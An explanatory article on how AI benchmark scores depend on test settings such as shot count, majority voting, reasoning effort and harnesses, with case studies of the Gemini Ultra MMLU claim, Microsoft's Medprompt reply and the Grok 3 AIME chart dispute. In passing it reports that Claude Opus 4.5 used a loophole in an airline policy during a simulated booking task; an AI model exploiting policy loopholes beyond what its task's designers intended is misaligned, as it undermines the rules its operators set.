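# How AI developers change the way they report benchmark scores as they compete

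## What a benchmark score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, short programming problems, or jobs that would take a person hours, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. GPQA Diamond, one of the most widely quoted benchmarks, consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

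AI developers publish scores when they release a model. The launch post on the developer's website usually includes a chart comparing the new model with its competitors. The system card, a much longer document, reports the developer's capability and safety tests. Scores also appear on leaderboards, which rank models from many developers on one benchmark, and in collections such as the hub of Epoch AI, a research group that runs some benchmarks itself and gathers other results from outside. A score is first-party if the model's developer produced it and third-party if anyone else did. Launch charts often also contain imported scores, which are rivals' figures that the developer copied from another publication without rerunning the test.

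Customers use benchmark scores to choose a product, and policymakers use them to judge how fast the technology is moving. Developers also use them to decide whether a model is fit to release, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. By the essay's account, most people never read the methodology and just compare the score with the previous one. Benchmarks can also influence a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped to dry up research funding for years, and how the image benchmark ImageNet revived interest in 2012.

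A benchmark score depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. Whoever runs the test decides how to present the questions, how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how to mark the answers. Any of these decisions can change the score.

### From the prompt to the grade

A shot is a solved example placed in the prompt before the real question, so "5-shot" means five examples and "zero-shot" means none. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, set out these terms. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The examples show the model what sort of text should come next, without retraining it. Early models needed this pattern because they had learned to continue text and little else. In *The Evolution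 of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives the classic settings of that period as 5-shot for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and 8-shot for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a car park that holds three cars when two more arrive. The model may print "5" at once or write out the addition first, depending on the prompt, and writing out the steps helps a great deal on problems with several of them. Testers originally had to supply examples of such reasoning. Later, as Lambert recounts, adding the line "Let's think step by step" had much the same effect, and today's reasoning models think before answering without it.

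A language model picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at one question can end differently, and the tester has to decide how many attempts to make and how to count them. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a single attempt solves. Testers often average it over several runs, which steadies the figure without raising it. Pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, and it does rise with k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out the usual way to estimate it. Their model Codex, an early OpenAI system for writing programs, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Running exactly k attempts and looking for a success would have given an unstable result, so they generated n = 200 answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity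 over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, and the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong.

Pass@k assumes there is a way to recognise the right answer among k attempts. Automatic tests can do this for code, but without them most of the gain from extra attempts disappears. A refined version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when tests were used to select the answer, but only 44.5% when the researchers submitted the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability.

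Majority voting, shown on charts as cons@k (for "consensus"), needs no such checker. The tester samples k answers and submits the most common one. Wang and colleagues raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 sampled chains of reasoning per problem. Anyone who wants that accuracy in practice has to pay for 40 answers to each question.

Tool access is permission to use search, code execution or other software during a test. A model that can run code can do a calculation in a few lines instead of working through it in writing. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how agents using search can find the original questions, or sites that repost them, so testers have to keep adding to a list of banned addresses.

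Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. In the results table of *simple-evals*, a small public library of tests that OpenAI kept up to date until July 2025, o3-mini scores 67.6% on GPQA at low effort, 74.9% at medium and 77.2% at high. Developers use different effort scales. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at five levels, from "none" to "xhigh", and the Chinese model Kimi K3 at "low", "high" and "max". Extra effort also helps some models more than others. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests the kind of data work large companies do, going from high to extra-high effort adds between 1.9 and 11.5 points for the GPT-6 and Claude models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high, its highest setting, a difference within the noise. A rule such as "run every model at its maximum"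 therefore suits some developers better than others, even though it sounds neutral.

The harness, which some sources call a scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, time limits and retries. It hardly matters for an exam question, but in a task of several hundred steps it controls what the model receives at each step, passes the model's commands to a computer, shortens the record when it grows too long, and ends the run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats every score on a long task as the joint product of a model and a harness. Epoch AI found that on coding tasks the harness affects the score more than any other choice in setting up the test. The test machine can also affect the score. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how a strict memory limit can stop a run during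 a momentary surge in memory use when the run would otherwise have succeeded.

The last factor is the grader, the logic that marks the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes graders made of code, which match text or run tests, from language models and human markers. All three can fail a good answer. According to Lambert, a mismatch between the format a model uses and the format the test expects can cut a score from 60% to nearly zero. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a simulated flight booking because it used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen.

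### One model, four scores

Suppose a benchmark has three questions, which a model answers correctly on 90%, 45% and 10% of attempts. Its wrong answers to the second question are spread over many values, each of them rare. Most of its wrong answers to the third question are identical.

| Way of counting | Easy question | Middle question | Hard question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 90% | 45% | 10% | 48% |
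| Vote over 64 answers (cons@64) | about 100% | about 100% | about 0% | about 67% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | about 100% | 91% | 34% | 75% |
| Four successes in four | 66% | 4% | about 0% | 23% |

Pass@1 is the average of 90, 45 and 10. Voting makes a right answer almost certain on the easy question. It does the same on the middle question, even though the model gets that question wrong more often than right, because about 29 of the 64 votes go to the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than a few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a model that is right only 30% of the time. On the hard question, the right answer gets about six votes and the popular mistake gets dozens, so a 10% chance of being right falls to almost zero. For pass@4, the chances of failing four times in a row are 0.1⁴, 0.55⁴ and 0.9⁴. Subtracting each from one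 and averaging the results gives 75%. The bottom row shows a measure that Anthropic writes as pass^k and recommends for agents that deal with customers, who expect the agent to work every time.

These figures all describe the same model, and each has a reasonable use. Pass@1 measures what a person gets by asking once, while pass@4 measures what a programmer gets by testing four drafts and keeping the one that runs. A chart that mixes such figures is misleading. If one developer reported cons@64 and a competitor reported pass@1, two identical models would appear more than 18 points apart.

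The spread of difficulty in the example is realistic. Chen and colleagues print three of their programming problems that Codex solves in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

The assumption that wrong answers are scattered matters more. If the wrong answers to the middle question all agreed, the right answer would win the vote only about one time in five, and cons@64 would fall to roughly 40%, below pass@1. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found a similar effect on real questions when he sampled 64 answers from two small models on every question of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. The overall scores still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the questions that gained from voting, though fewer, could gain a lot. Voting probably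 hurt partly because GPQA offers only four options per question, so wrong answers can't scatter much, though Bahuguna did not test this. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derives conditions under which a score first rises with the number of votes and then falls. Voting often raises a score, but a developer has to try it to find out, and then knows which score is higher.

### How much of a gap is noise

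With every setting fixed, a score would still come out differently on another set of questions of the same kind. The standard error measures how much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is then the typical distance between the score on the questions drawn and the score the model would get on the whole pool. For n independent questions it is

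SE = √( Var(s) / n )

where Var(s) is the variance of the scores on the individual questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong and the average score is p, this reduces to

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. A model that gets 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the interval runs from about 74% to 86%. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition that yields 30 problems a year, the same 80% has a standard error of 7.3 points.

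The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both contribute error. Its standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 4 points for two models near 80% on GPQA Diamond, so a gap must be nearly 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. When both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing their results question by question, which reduces the uncertainty because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed falls to less than 6 points. This calculation requires the result on every question, but a developer who copies a rival's score normally has only the average.

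Repeating a test averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it cannot make up for having few questions. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds. Related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, also make the score less certain. On the reading test DROP, he found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

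Launch posts rarely mention any of this. *evalci* (2026), a paper describing statistical software for these calculations, criticizes researchers for still largely reporting scores as exact measurements, without error bars. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases is noise.

Some differences in settings have effects too small to distinguish from that noise. Epoch AI found that four public libraries for running GPQA Diamond differ in prompt wording and level of randomness. When it varied these for one of OpenAI's open models, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is not a significant difference on 198 questions. But a standard error covers only chance variation, and larger changes in settings can produce differences that aren't due to chance. The gap between 48% and 67% in the three-question example would be just as wide with a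 million questions of those three kinds.

### Why developers change the settings

Since GPT-3, developers have moved towards giving models benchmark questions without examples, letting them reason at length before answering, and running them inside elaborate harnesses. The two main explanations for these changes are compatible, which makes them hard to separate.

According to the measurement account, models and products changed, and the old settings stopped measuring them well. Lambert's history supports this for the examples in the prompt, which lost their purpose once developers had trained models to answer questions directly. He says everyone had moved to zero-shot prompts by early 2025. OpenAI gave the same reason in its library, calling few-shot prompts "carryovers from evaluating base models" and arguing that plain instructions with chain-of-thought better reflect realistic use, though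 it kept three examples for DROP. The same reasoning applies to the harness, because developers now train models inside their own harnesses, and Lambert argues that testing a model in an unfamiliar one understates what it can do.

According to the competitive account, each developer picks the settings that make its own model look best, and rivals must follow. In the three-question example, a developer that reports pass@1 while a competitor reports cons@64 looks 18 points behind, even though its model is equally good. It can close the gap immediately by adopting the vote too. Zhang and colleagues note that companies have strong competitive reasons to make their harnesses differ. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues more bluntly that big new numbers help generate publicity and that every company currently benefits from the ambiguity that comes from reporting its own numbers.

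First-party scores can still be accurate. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for their best models between 2023 and 2025 with its own runs, and found that most agreed closely. This is good evidence that developers do not simply inflate their scores on a simple test. It is weaker evidence about how they choose among several legitimate settings, and weaker still about long tasks, which have more settings to choose from. Some changes also have no motive. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the hypothetical example of a team that plans ten runs of a test in the weeks before a launch, loses three to technical faults, and reports an average over five because everyone else is ready to launch.

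Under both accounts, a new setting will usually produce a higher score, so a higher score can't show which account is right. Three questions are more useful for deciding between them.

*Did the developer measure its rivals the same way?* If a setting measures models better, the developer should use it for rivals' models too. The table in OpenAI's *simple-evals* lists imported scores for ten models from other companies and gives the prompt for each as "unknown", which is candid but makes the comparison imprecise. For instance, it lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 83.7 on MMLU, although Google had launched the model with a headline figure of 90%. A developer may import scores in good faith to save money, since a thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000, according to a figure that Lambert passes on. For agents, "the same way" could mean using one harness for all models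 or testing each model in its own best harness. Both are defensible, and they can produce different winners.

When a developer changes a benchmark setting, reporting scores under both the old and new settings lets readers see how much of an improvement came from the model and how much from the setting. OpenAI did this for reasoning effort, with separate rows for low, medium and high. A developer may drop an old setting because it sincerely believes the setting is obsolete, so a missing row is weak evidence of selective reporting when scores on the benchmark are already near the maximum. It is stronger evidence when the old setting would have shown little or no progress.

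Nobody outside the company can directly observe whether a developer would have kept a change in test settings if it had lowered the score, and people inside may not know either. There are indirect signs, though. A developer who announces the settings before running the test, or keeps them from release to release whatever the results, has given up the chance to choose them by result. Publishing a worse result under a new setting is another sign, if the loss is big enough to hurt. OpenAI's table shows o3 scoring slightly lower at high effort than at low on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (48.6 against 49.4), but a loss of 0.8 points in a table for specialists does a company very little harm.

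## Gemini Ultra and the 90% score on MMLU, 2023

Testing language models with examples in the prompt goes back to GPT-3. Brown and colleagues gave that model as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100, although they thought that one example or none made the fairest comparison with people. Four months later, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and sets aside five in each subject as examples. The prompt names the subject, shows those five questions with their answers, and then gives the new question followed by "Answer:". The tester counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as its answer, so the model never writes out any reasoning. GPT-3 scored 43.9% with examples and about 37.7%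 without, compared with 25% for guessing.

Other developers kept to five examples on MMLU. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla, gives its 5-shot score as 67.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 86.4% for GPT-4, also at 5-shot, next to rivals' 5-shot scores. OpenAI was less strict on other benchmarks. It used 25 examples for GPT-4 on a school science test, while the best rival score used eight, and three examples on DROP, while the rival score used one. It printed the number of examples under each score, so a careful reader could see the difference.

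Researchers disagreed early on about what the examples in a prompt do. Many thought GPT-3 learned the task from them. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) argued that they may only show the model which task to perform, since a few translated sentences can't teach French. If so, a model that reliably follows instructions should need no examples.

Two methods from Google researchers then gave testers more options. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked solutions in the prompt and got a record score on GSM8K from Google's PaLM-540B. The voting method of Wang and colleagues raised that score by another 18 points. It helped less on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions more similar to MMLU, where it raised PaLM's score from 85.2% to 88.7%.

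### The launch and the method behind the score

On 6 December 2023, Google's chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind announced in *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. They credited a "new benchmark approach" that let the model think more carefully before answering hard questions. The claim about careful thinking reached the general public through headlines such as the BBC's *Google claims new Gemini AI 'thinks more carefully'*.

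The human score of 89.8% was a rough estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile of real test-takers where they could find it, about 87% for the American medical licensing exam, and made "an educated guess" for the rest. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%. With about 14,000 test questions, the 95% confidence interval around that score is roughly half a point either way, so a lead of a quarter of a point over a rough estimate means very little. In *Gemini 1.0*, the blogger thezvi was sarcastic about the score falling just above the human one.

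Google put the 90.0% beside GPT-4's 86.4% on its product page. The page, as it stood in early 2024, labels GPT-4's score "5-shot (reported)" and has a footnote explaining that the evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques". Gemini Ultra's score came from a procedure that Google called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought and abbreviated to CoT@32. The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, describes how it works:

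1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. The tester counts the answers and finds the most common letter.
3. If that letter's share of the 32 answers is above a threshold, the tester submits it.
4. If it isn't, the tester ignores all 32 and submits the letter that the model considers most probable without any reasoning. This is the "greedy" answer.

Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains end in B, its share is 75% and the tester submits B. If 12 end in B, 11 in C and 9 in D, B's share is only 38%, so the tester falls back on the greedy answer, which may well be C. Google chose the actual threshold separately for each model, using the 1,540 MMLU validation questions that Hendrycks and colleagues had set aside for this kind of tuning. The method takes far more computation than the original procedure, because running the whole test requires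 about 450,000 chains of reasoning instead of one letter per question.

### How much came from the method

An appendix to the report compares the method with simpler ones on both Gemini Ultra and GPT-4. Google ran its own tests of GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid interface in November 2023. The 5-shot scores in the top row come from the report's main table, which uses OpenAI's published score for GPT-4.

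| Setting on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 chains of reasoning, no routing | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 chains of reasoning, with routing | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 2.7 points when both models used Google's method, compared with 3.6 in the headline. The smaller lead is still far too large to be noise on a test of this size, but Gemini Ultra led only under that method. GPT-4 was ahead at 5-shot and with a plain majority vote, and the two were level on greedy answers.

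Voting alone raised Gemini Ultra's score one point above its greedy answers, and routing added five more. The routed method uses the vote when agreement among the chains passes a threshold, and the greedy answer otherwise. Its six-point advantage over greedy answers must therefore come from questions where the chains agreed, and its five-point advantage over plain voting from questions where they didn't. This means plain voting had gained six points on the first group and lost five on the second, and routing avoided that loss. GPT-4 had no such loss to recover. Google's explanation is that reasoning can do worse than an immediate answer when a model is clearly inconsistent. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the effect was so large for Gemini Ultra and absent for GPT-4.

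OpenAI and Google also got different scores for GPT-4 without reasoning on the same questions, 86.4% and 84.2% respectively. OpenAI had tested the base model, before its training as a chat assistant, while Google presumably tested the chat version. That could explain the gap of about two points, as could the wording of the prompts. The gap is not much smaller than the lead in dispute.

### The objections and Google's answer

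Critics quickly noticed the mismatch. In the forum post *Gemini vs. GPT4*, patrickvonplaten listed only the tests run under comparable settings for both models. GPT-4 led on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (95.3 against 87.8), while Gemini Ultra led by half a point or less on two others. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called the comparison in the launch post flawed. It also relayed the defence of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who pointed out that the technical paper compares the models under the same setting and that Gemini Ultra still wins there.

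Dean was right about the paper. Google tested its main rival, GPT-4, with the new method and published Gemini Ultra's lower score under the old one. Many launches since have disclosed less. But Google's headline should have compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with the 87.29% it had measured for GPT-4, which would still have put Gemini first. It used GPT-4's older 86.4% instead, which made the lead look about a third larger, and left the explanation to a footnote.

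Google evidently compared several settings and promoted the best one, so it probably would not have kept the method if it had lowered the score. The report introduces the method with the finding that Gemini Ultra "achieves highest accuracy" with it, and the appendix contains results for simpler settings in which Gemini Ultra was not ahead. That doesn't make the 90% false, and the launch post's underlying idea, that a model should reason before it answers a hard question, has held up well. But the score came from a procedure that chatbot users had no obvious way to request, and Thezvi wondered when a paying customer would be able to switch it on.

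A second mismatch in the report attracted less attention. Google reports that Gemini Ultra scored 94.4% on GSM8K with a vote over 32 answers, and says GPT-4 scored 92% with "the same prompting technique". But Google's table lists GPT-4 at 5-shot with chain-of-thought and no vote, which agrees with OpenAI's account. OpenAI also had an advantage, because it had included part of the GSM8K training questions in GPT-4's training data. Google also notes this in its table.

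On HellaSwag, by contrast, Google showed some restraint. It found that a hundred extra training steps on certain website extracts would raise Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, above GPT-4's, but reported 87.8% because it considered the higher score a product of contaminated data. Google therefore accepted a clear loss on HellaSwag in its main table, though it chose the most flattering setting on another benchmark. Thezvi saw honesty about benchmarks as an important sign of how seriously DeepMind takes safety, and found worrying signs in this launch.

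### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded the following week with a more elaborate method. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reported 90.10% for GPT-4 on MMLU, from work that took "just a couple of days". The researchers started from Medprompt, a prompting strategy they had developed for medical questions, which combines the results of several calls to the model. Five calls per question gave 89.1% and twenty gave 89.56%. They then added simpler prompts and a rule for combining the resulting answers with Medprompt's according to the model's confidence. They noted that Google had used a related method.

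Microsoft's new record with GPT-4 was 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra's score, a difference of about eight questions out of 14,000. Gemini Ultra wasn't yet available to outsiders, so Microsoft used the score Google had reported, and nobody knows what the model would have scored with Microsoft's method. Outsiders couldn't easily repeat the GPT-4 result because the method needed confidence values that OpenAI's public interface did not then provide. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* said that such small differences mattered mainly for publicity.

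This exchange fits the explanation that developers change test settings to compete better than Google's launch alone does. Google had shown that a change of method could raise a score by six points, and a week later Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, reported a score for GPT-4 nearly four points above the published one. Microsoft advised readers to start with simple prompts to establish a baseline, and its table gives GPT-4's results with such prompts on six other benchmarks. For MMLU, however, it led with the setting that put GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra.

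### The Carnegie Mellon rerun

With Gemini Ultra still unreleased, independent researchers tested Gemini Pro, the next size down. Google had reported that Gemini Pro scored 71.8% on MMLU at 5-shot and 79.13% with the routed method over eight chains. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University gave identical prompts to Gemini Pro, two OpenAI models and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral.

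| MMLU, Carnegie Mellon | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 65.22% | 67.75% | 80.48% | 68.81% |
| 5-shot with chain-of-thought | 62.09% | 70.07% | 78.95% | 59.57% |

These figures are from the revised paper. The first version gave Gemini Pro slightly lower scores, 64.1% and 60.6%, and The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* reported that the results contradicted Google's.

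The chain-of-thought scores are not directly comparable. Google's 79.13% came from eight chains with routing, while Akter and colleagues got 62.09% from a single chain because they considered voting too expensive for many users. The 5-shot scores are nominally comparable, so their gap of 6.6 points is harder to dismiss. Google had Gemini Pro 1.8 points above GPT-3.5 on that measure, while Akter and colleagues had it 2.5 points below.

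The researchers attributed the gap to sensitivity to prompts, and their marking rules show how that could happen. In the 5-shot test, they counted only the first character of the reply, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence scored zero. In the chain-of-thought test, they recorded C when they couldn't find an answer. Gemini Pro also picked D far too often, possibly because Google had trained it less on multiple-choice questions. The researchers consulted the Gemini team but adopted its prompts only where they worked better for every model. This rule prevented them from tailoring prompts to one model, but it also excluded any prompt that would have helped only Gemini Pro.

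The researchers also switched off safety filters for the scores above. With the filters on, Gemini Pro responded to only 28% of MMLU's questions on human sexuality. If a tester had left them on and counted blocked questions as wrong, the score would have reflected Google's filtering policy as well as the model's knowledge.

The rerun shows that "5-shot" does not specify a test precisely enough for two laboratories to be sure of getting the same score. It did not test Gemini Ultra or the routed method, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 90%.

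### How the examples disappeared

OpenAI dropped the examples from its prompts for most tests when it published its *simple-evals* library in 2024. According to a copy of the original description on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the first scores date from the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. With the library's plain instruction and chain-of-thought, GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.7% on MMLU, almost the same as GPT-4's score a year earlier with five examples and no reasoning. Readers could not tell how much of that similarity was a coincidence of settings, because the table has no 5-shot score for either model.

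The scores OpenAI imported repeated Google's mismatch, this time in OpenAI's favor. The 83.7% that the library lists for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the 5-shot score from Google's report, which gives the setting directly beneath the score. OpenAI was comparing its own models, which reasoned before answering, with a rival that had not. The comparison was less prominent than a launch headline, but the mismatch still skewed it, making Gemini Ultra appear three points behind GPT-4 Turbo.

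Publications then repeated scores without their settings. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on the Chinese GLM-4 models, lists 86.4 for the original GPT-4 and 84.7 and 86.7 for two versions of GPT-4 Turbo in a single MMLU column. The first score matches OpenAI's 5-shot result, and the other two match the library's zero-shot results with reasoning. A reader of that column would conclude that the first GPT-4 Turbo was worse than the original GPT-4, which may be true, but scores obtained with different settings don't establish it.

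Developers had much less reason to put examples in prompts once models were trained to reason before answering. Microsoft's *From Medprompt to o1* found that examples hindered OpenAI's o1, and that o1's preview version did much better without special prompting than the GPT-4 models did with Medprompt. Voting still helped but took a lot of compute, and it soon reappeared in the launch charts of reasoning models. These methods could add little more to MMLU scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 90.2% in April 2025 with a plain instruction and no examples, and o3 scored 92.8% at low reasoning effort and 93.3% at high.

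Some developers still report the shot count. The last version of OpenAI's table gives it in only one column heading, as "3-shot" beside DROP. NVIDIA, which includes OpenAI's library in its own testing software, still writes "0-shot CoT" next to the individual language versions of MMLU. That label doesn't show how long a reasoning model may think, which now matters more than the shot count.

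## Majority voting in reasoning-model charts, from o1 to Grok 3 and after

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A chart in the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), shows two scores on each bar. The solid part is pass@1, and the shaded part is cons@64, the score from a majority vote over 64 answers. An appendix gives both numbers for o1, for the early version that OpenAI released that day as o1-preview, and for the older GPT-4o.

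| Benchmark and way of counting | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, cons@64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, cons@64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| GPQA biology questions, pass@1 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| GPQA biology questions, cons@64 | 63.2% | 73.7% | 68.4% |

Majority voting raised o1's score by nine points on AIME and by less than one on GPQA Diamond. On the biology questions, it lowered o1's score slightly and put o1-preview ahead. That lead means little, because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 19 questions, on which the two models would differ by one answer. Still, OpenAI applied voting to every model in the comparison, reported each model's single-attempt score as well, and published a result that voting had made worse.

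OpenAI was less careful in the post's opening sentence, which ranks o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME without saying how the model was run. OpenAI bases that rank on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which it got by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and using a learned scoring function to choose among them. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 11.1. OpenAI explains this several paragraphs after the opening sentence.

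According to Lambert in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), many readers also missed the meaning of the shading because OpenAI had explained it in only one figure caption. When OpenAI previewed o3 that December, it announced a rating of 2727 on the competitive programming site Codeforces. Lambert notes that this score came from a vote over an undisclosed number of answers.

In the chart that OpenAI (2025) published with o3-mini on 31 January 2025, majority voting was used only for the older models. Their bars are grey and o3-mini's are yellow, and the text explains that the grey shaded regions show the vote over 64 answers. On AIME 2024, o3-mini beat the older models' voted scores with a single attempt, at least at high effort. The chart's description puts o3-mini at 83.6%, and OpenAI later listed 87.3%, while o1 had reached 83.3% with the vote.

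### The Grok 3 chart

Elon Musk's company xAI adopted the two-part bar less than three weeks later. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that xAI's new reasoning model scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a contest held only a week earlier. xAI labels the score "cons@64" and describes this as the highest level of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. The chart shows majority-vote scores in light blue above the single-attempt scores. It also includes OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, without a majority-vote score.

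Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* lists the scores. The o3-mini score comes from MathArena, an independent site that tests models on recent math competitions.

| AIME 2025 | One attempt (pass@1) | Vote over 64 answers (cons@64) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | no score in the chart |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

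On single attempts, o3-mini comes first and Grok 3 last. Ranking the models by their tallest bars reverses the order. o3-mini would have needed 6.7 more points from voting, or two problems out of 30, to match Grok 3's voted score. Voting had raised o1's score by nine points on the previous year's contest, so a tie was quite possible, though a model that already solves most problems has less to gain.

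The ranking on single attempts is also uncertain. If each model had tried each problem once, the nine-point gap between o3-mini and Grok 3 would have a standard error of about ten points, and repeated attempts would only partly reduce that error. The voted score of 90.8% suggests that xAI averaged several votes or split ties, because a single vote on each of 30 problems can produce 90.0% or 93.3% but nothing in between.

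On 20 February, Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of having incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and said o3-mini was better than Grok 3 in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces both posts and summarizes the TechCrunch report of 22 February that brought the dispute to a wider audience. TechCrunch pointed out that xAI's chart omitted o3-mini's majority-vote score, and noted that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts of its own models.

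Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had used the same chart design, with voted scores on top of single-attempt scores, in two launches, and xAI labelled its own vote openly. But OpenAI had compared only its own models. In the o1 chart every model got the vote, and in the o3-mini chart the vote helped the models that OpenAI wanted to show it had surpassed. Data Phoenix argues that the o3-mini chart showed o3-mini beating o1 even when o1 had the advantage. xAI, by contrast, gave the vote to the models it was promoting and withheld it from a competitor.

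xAI could probably have measured o3-mini the same way. OpenAI had begun offering the model to selected developers through its paid API on 31 January, and a vote on 30 problems, with 64 answers to each, takes 1,920 answers. That is a small job for a company that had just trained a model on what it called ten times the compute of earlier leading systems. A week was short notice, but if xAI didn't have time to run the test, it could have drawn all the bars at pass@1.

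xAI does better on disclosure, since a reader who understood the shading could recover the single-attempt ranking from the chart. The text of the post gives only the 93.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had also criticized the Gemini launch, wrote in *Grok Grok* that xAI was "more or less cheating" with the light blue area, though he added that it wasn't lying. Nobody outside xAI knows whether it would have shown the vote if voting had hurt. On this benchmark, though, the vote was the only thing that put Grok 3 in front.

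Power overstated his case too. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. His claim about "every eval" can be true only if he meant just the larger Grok 3.

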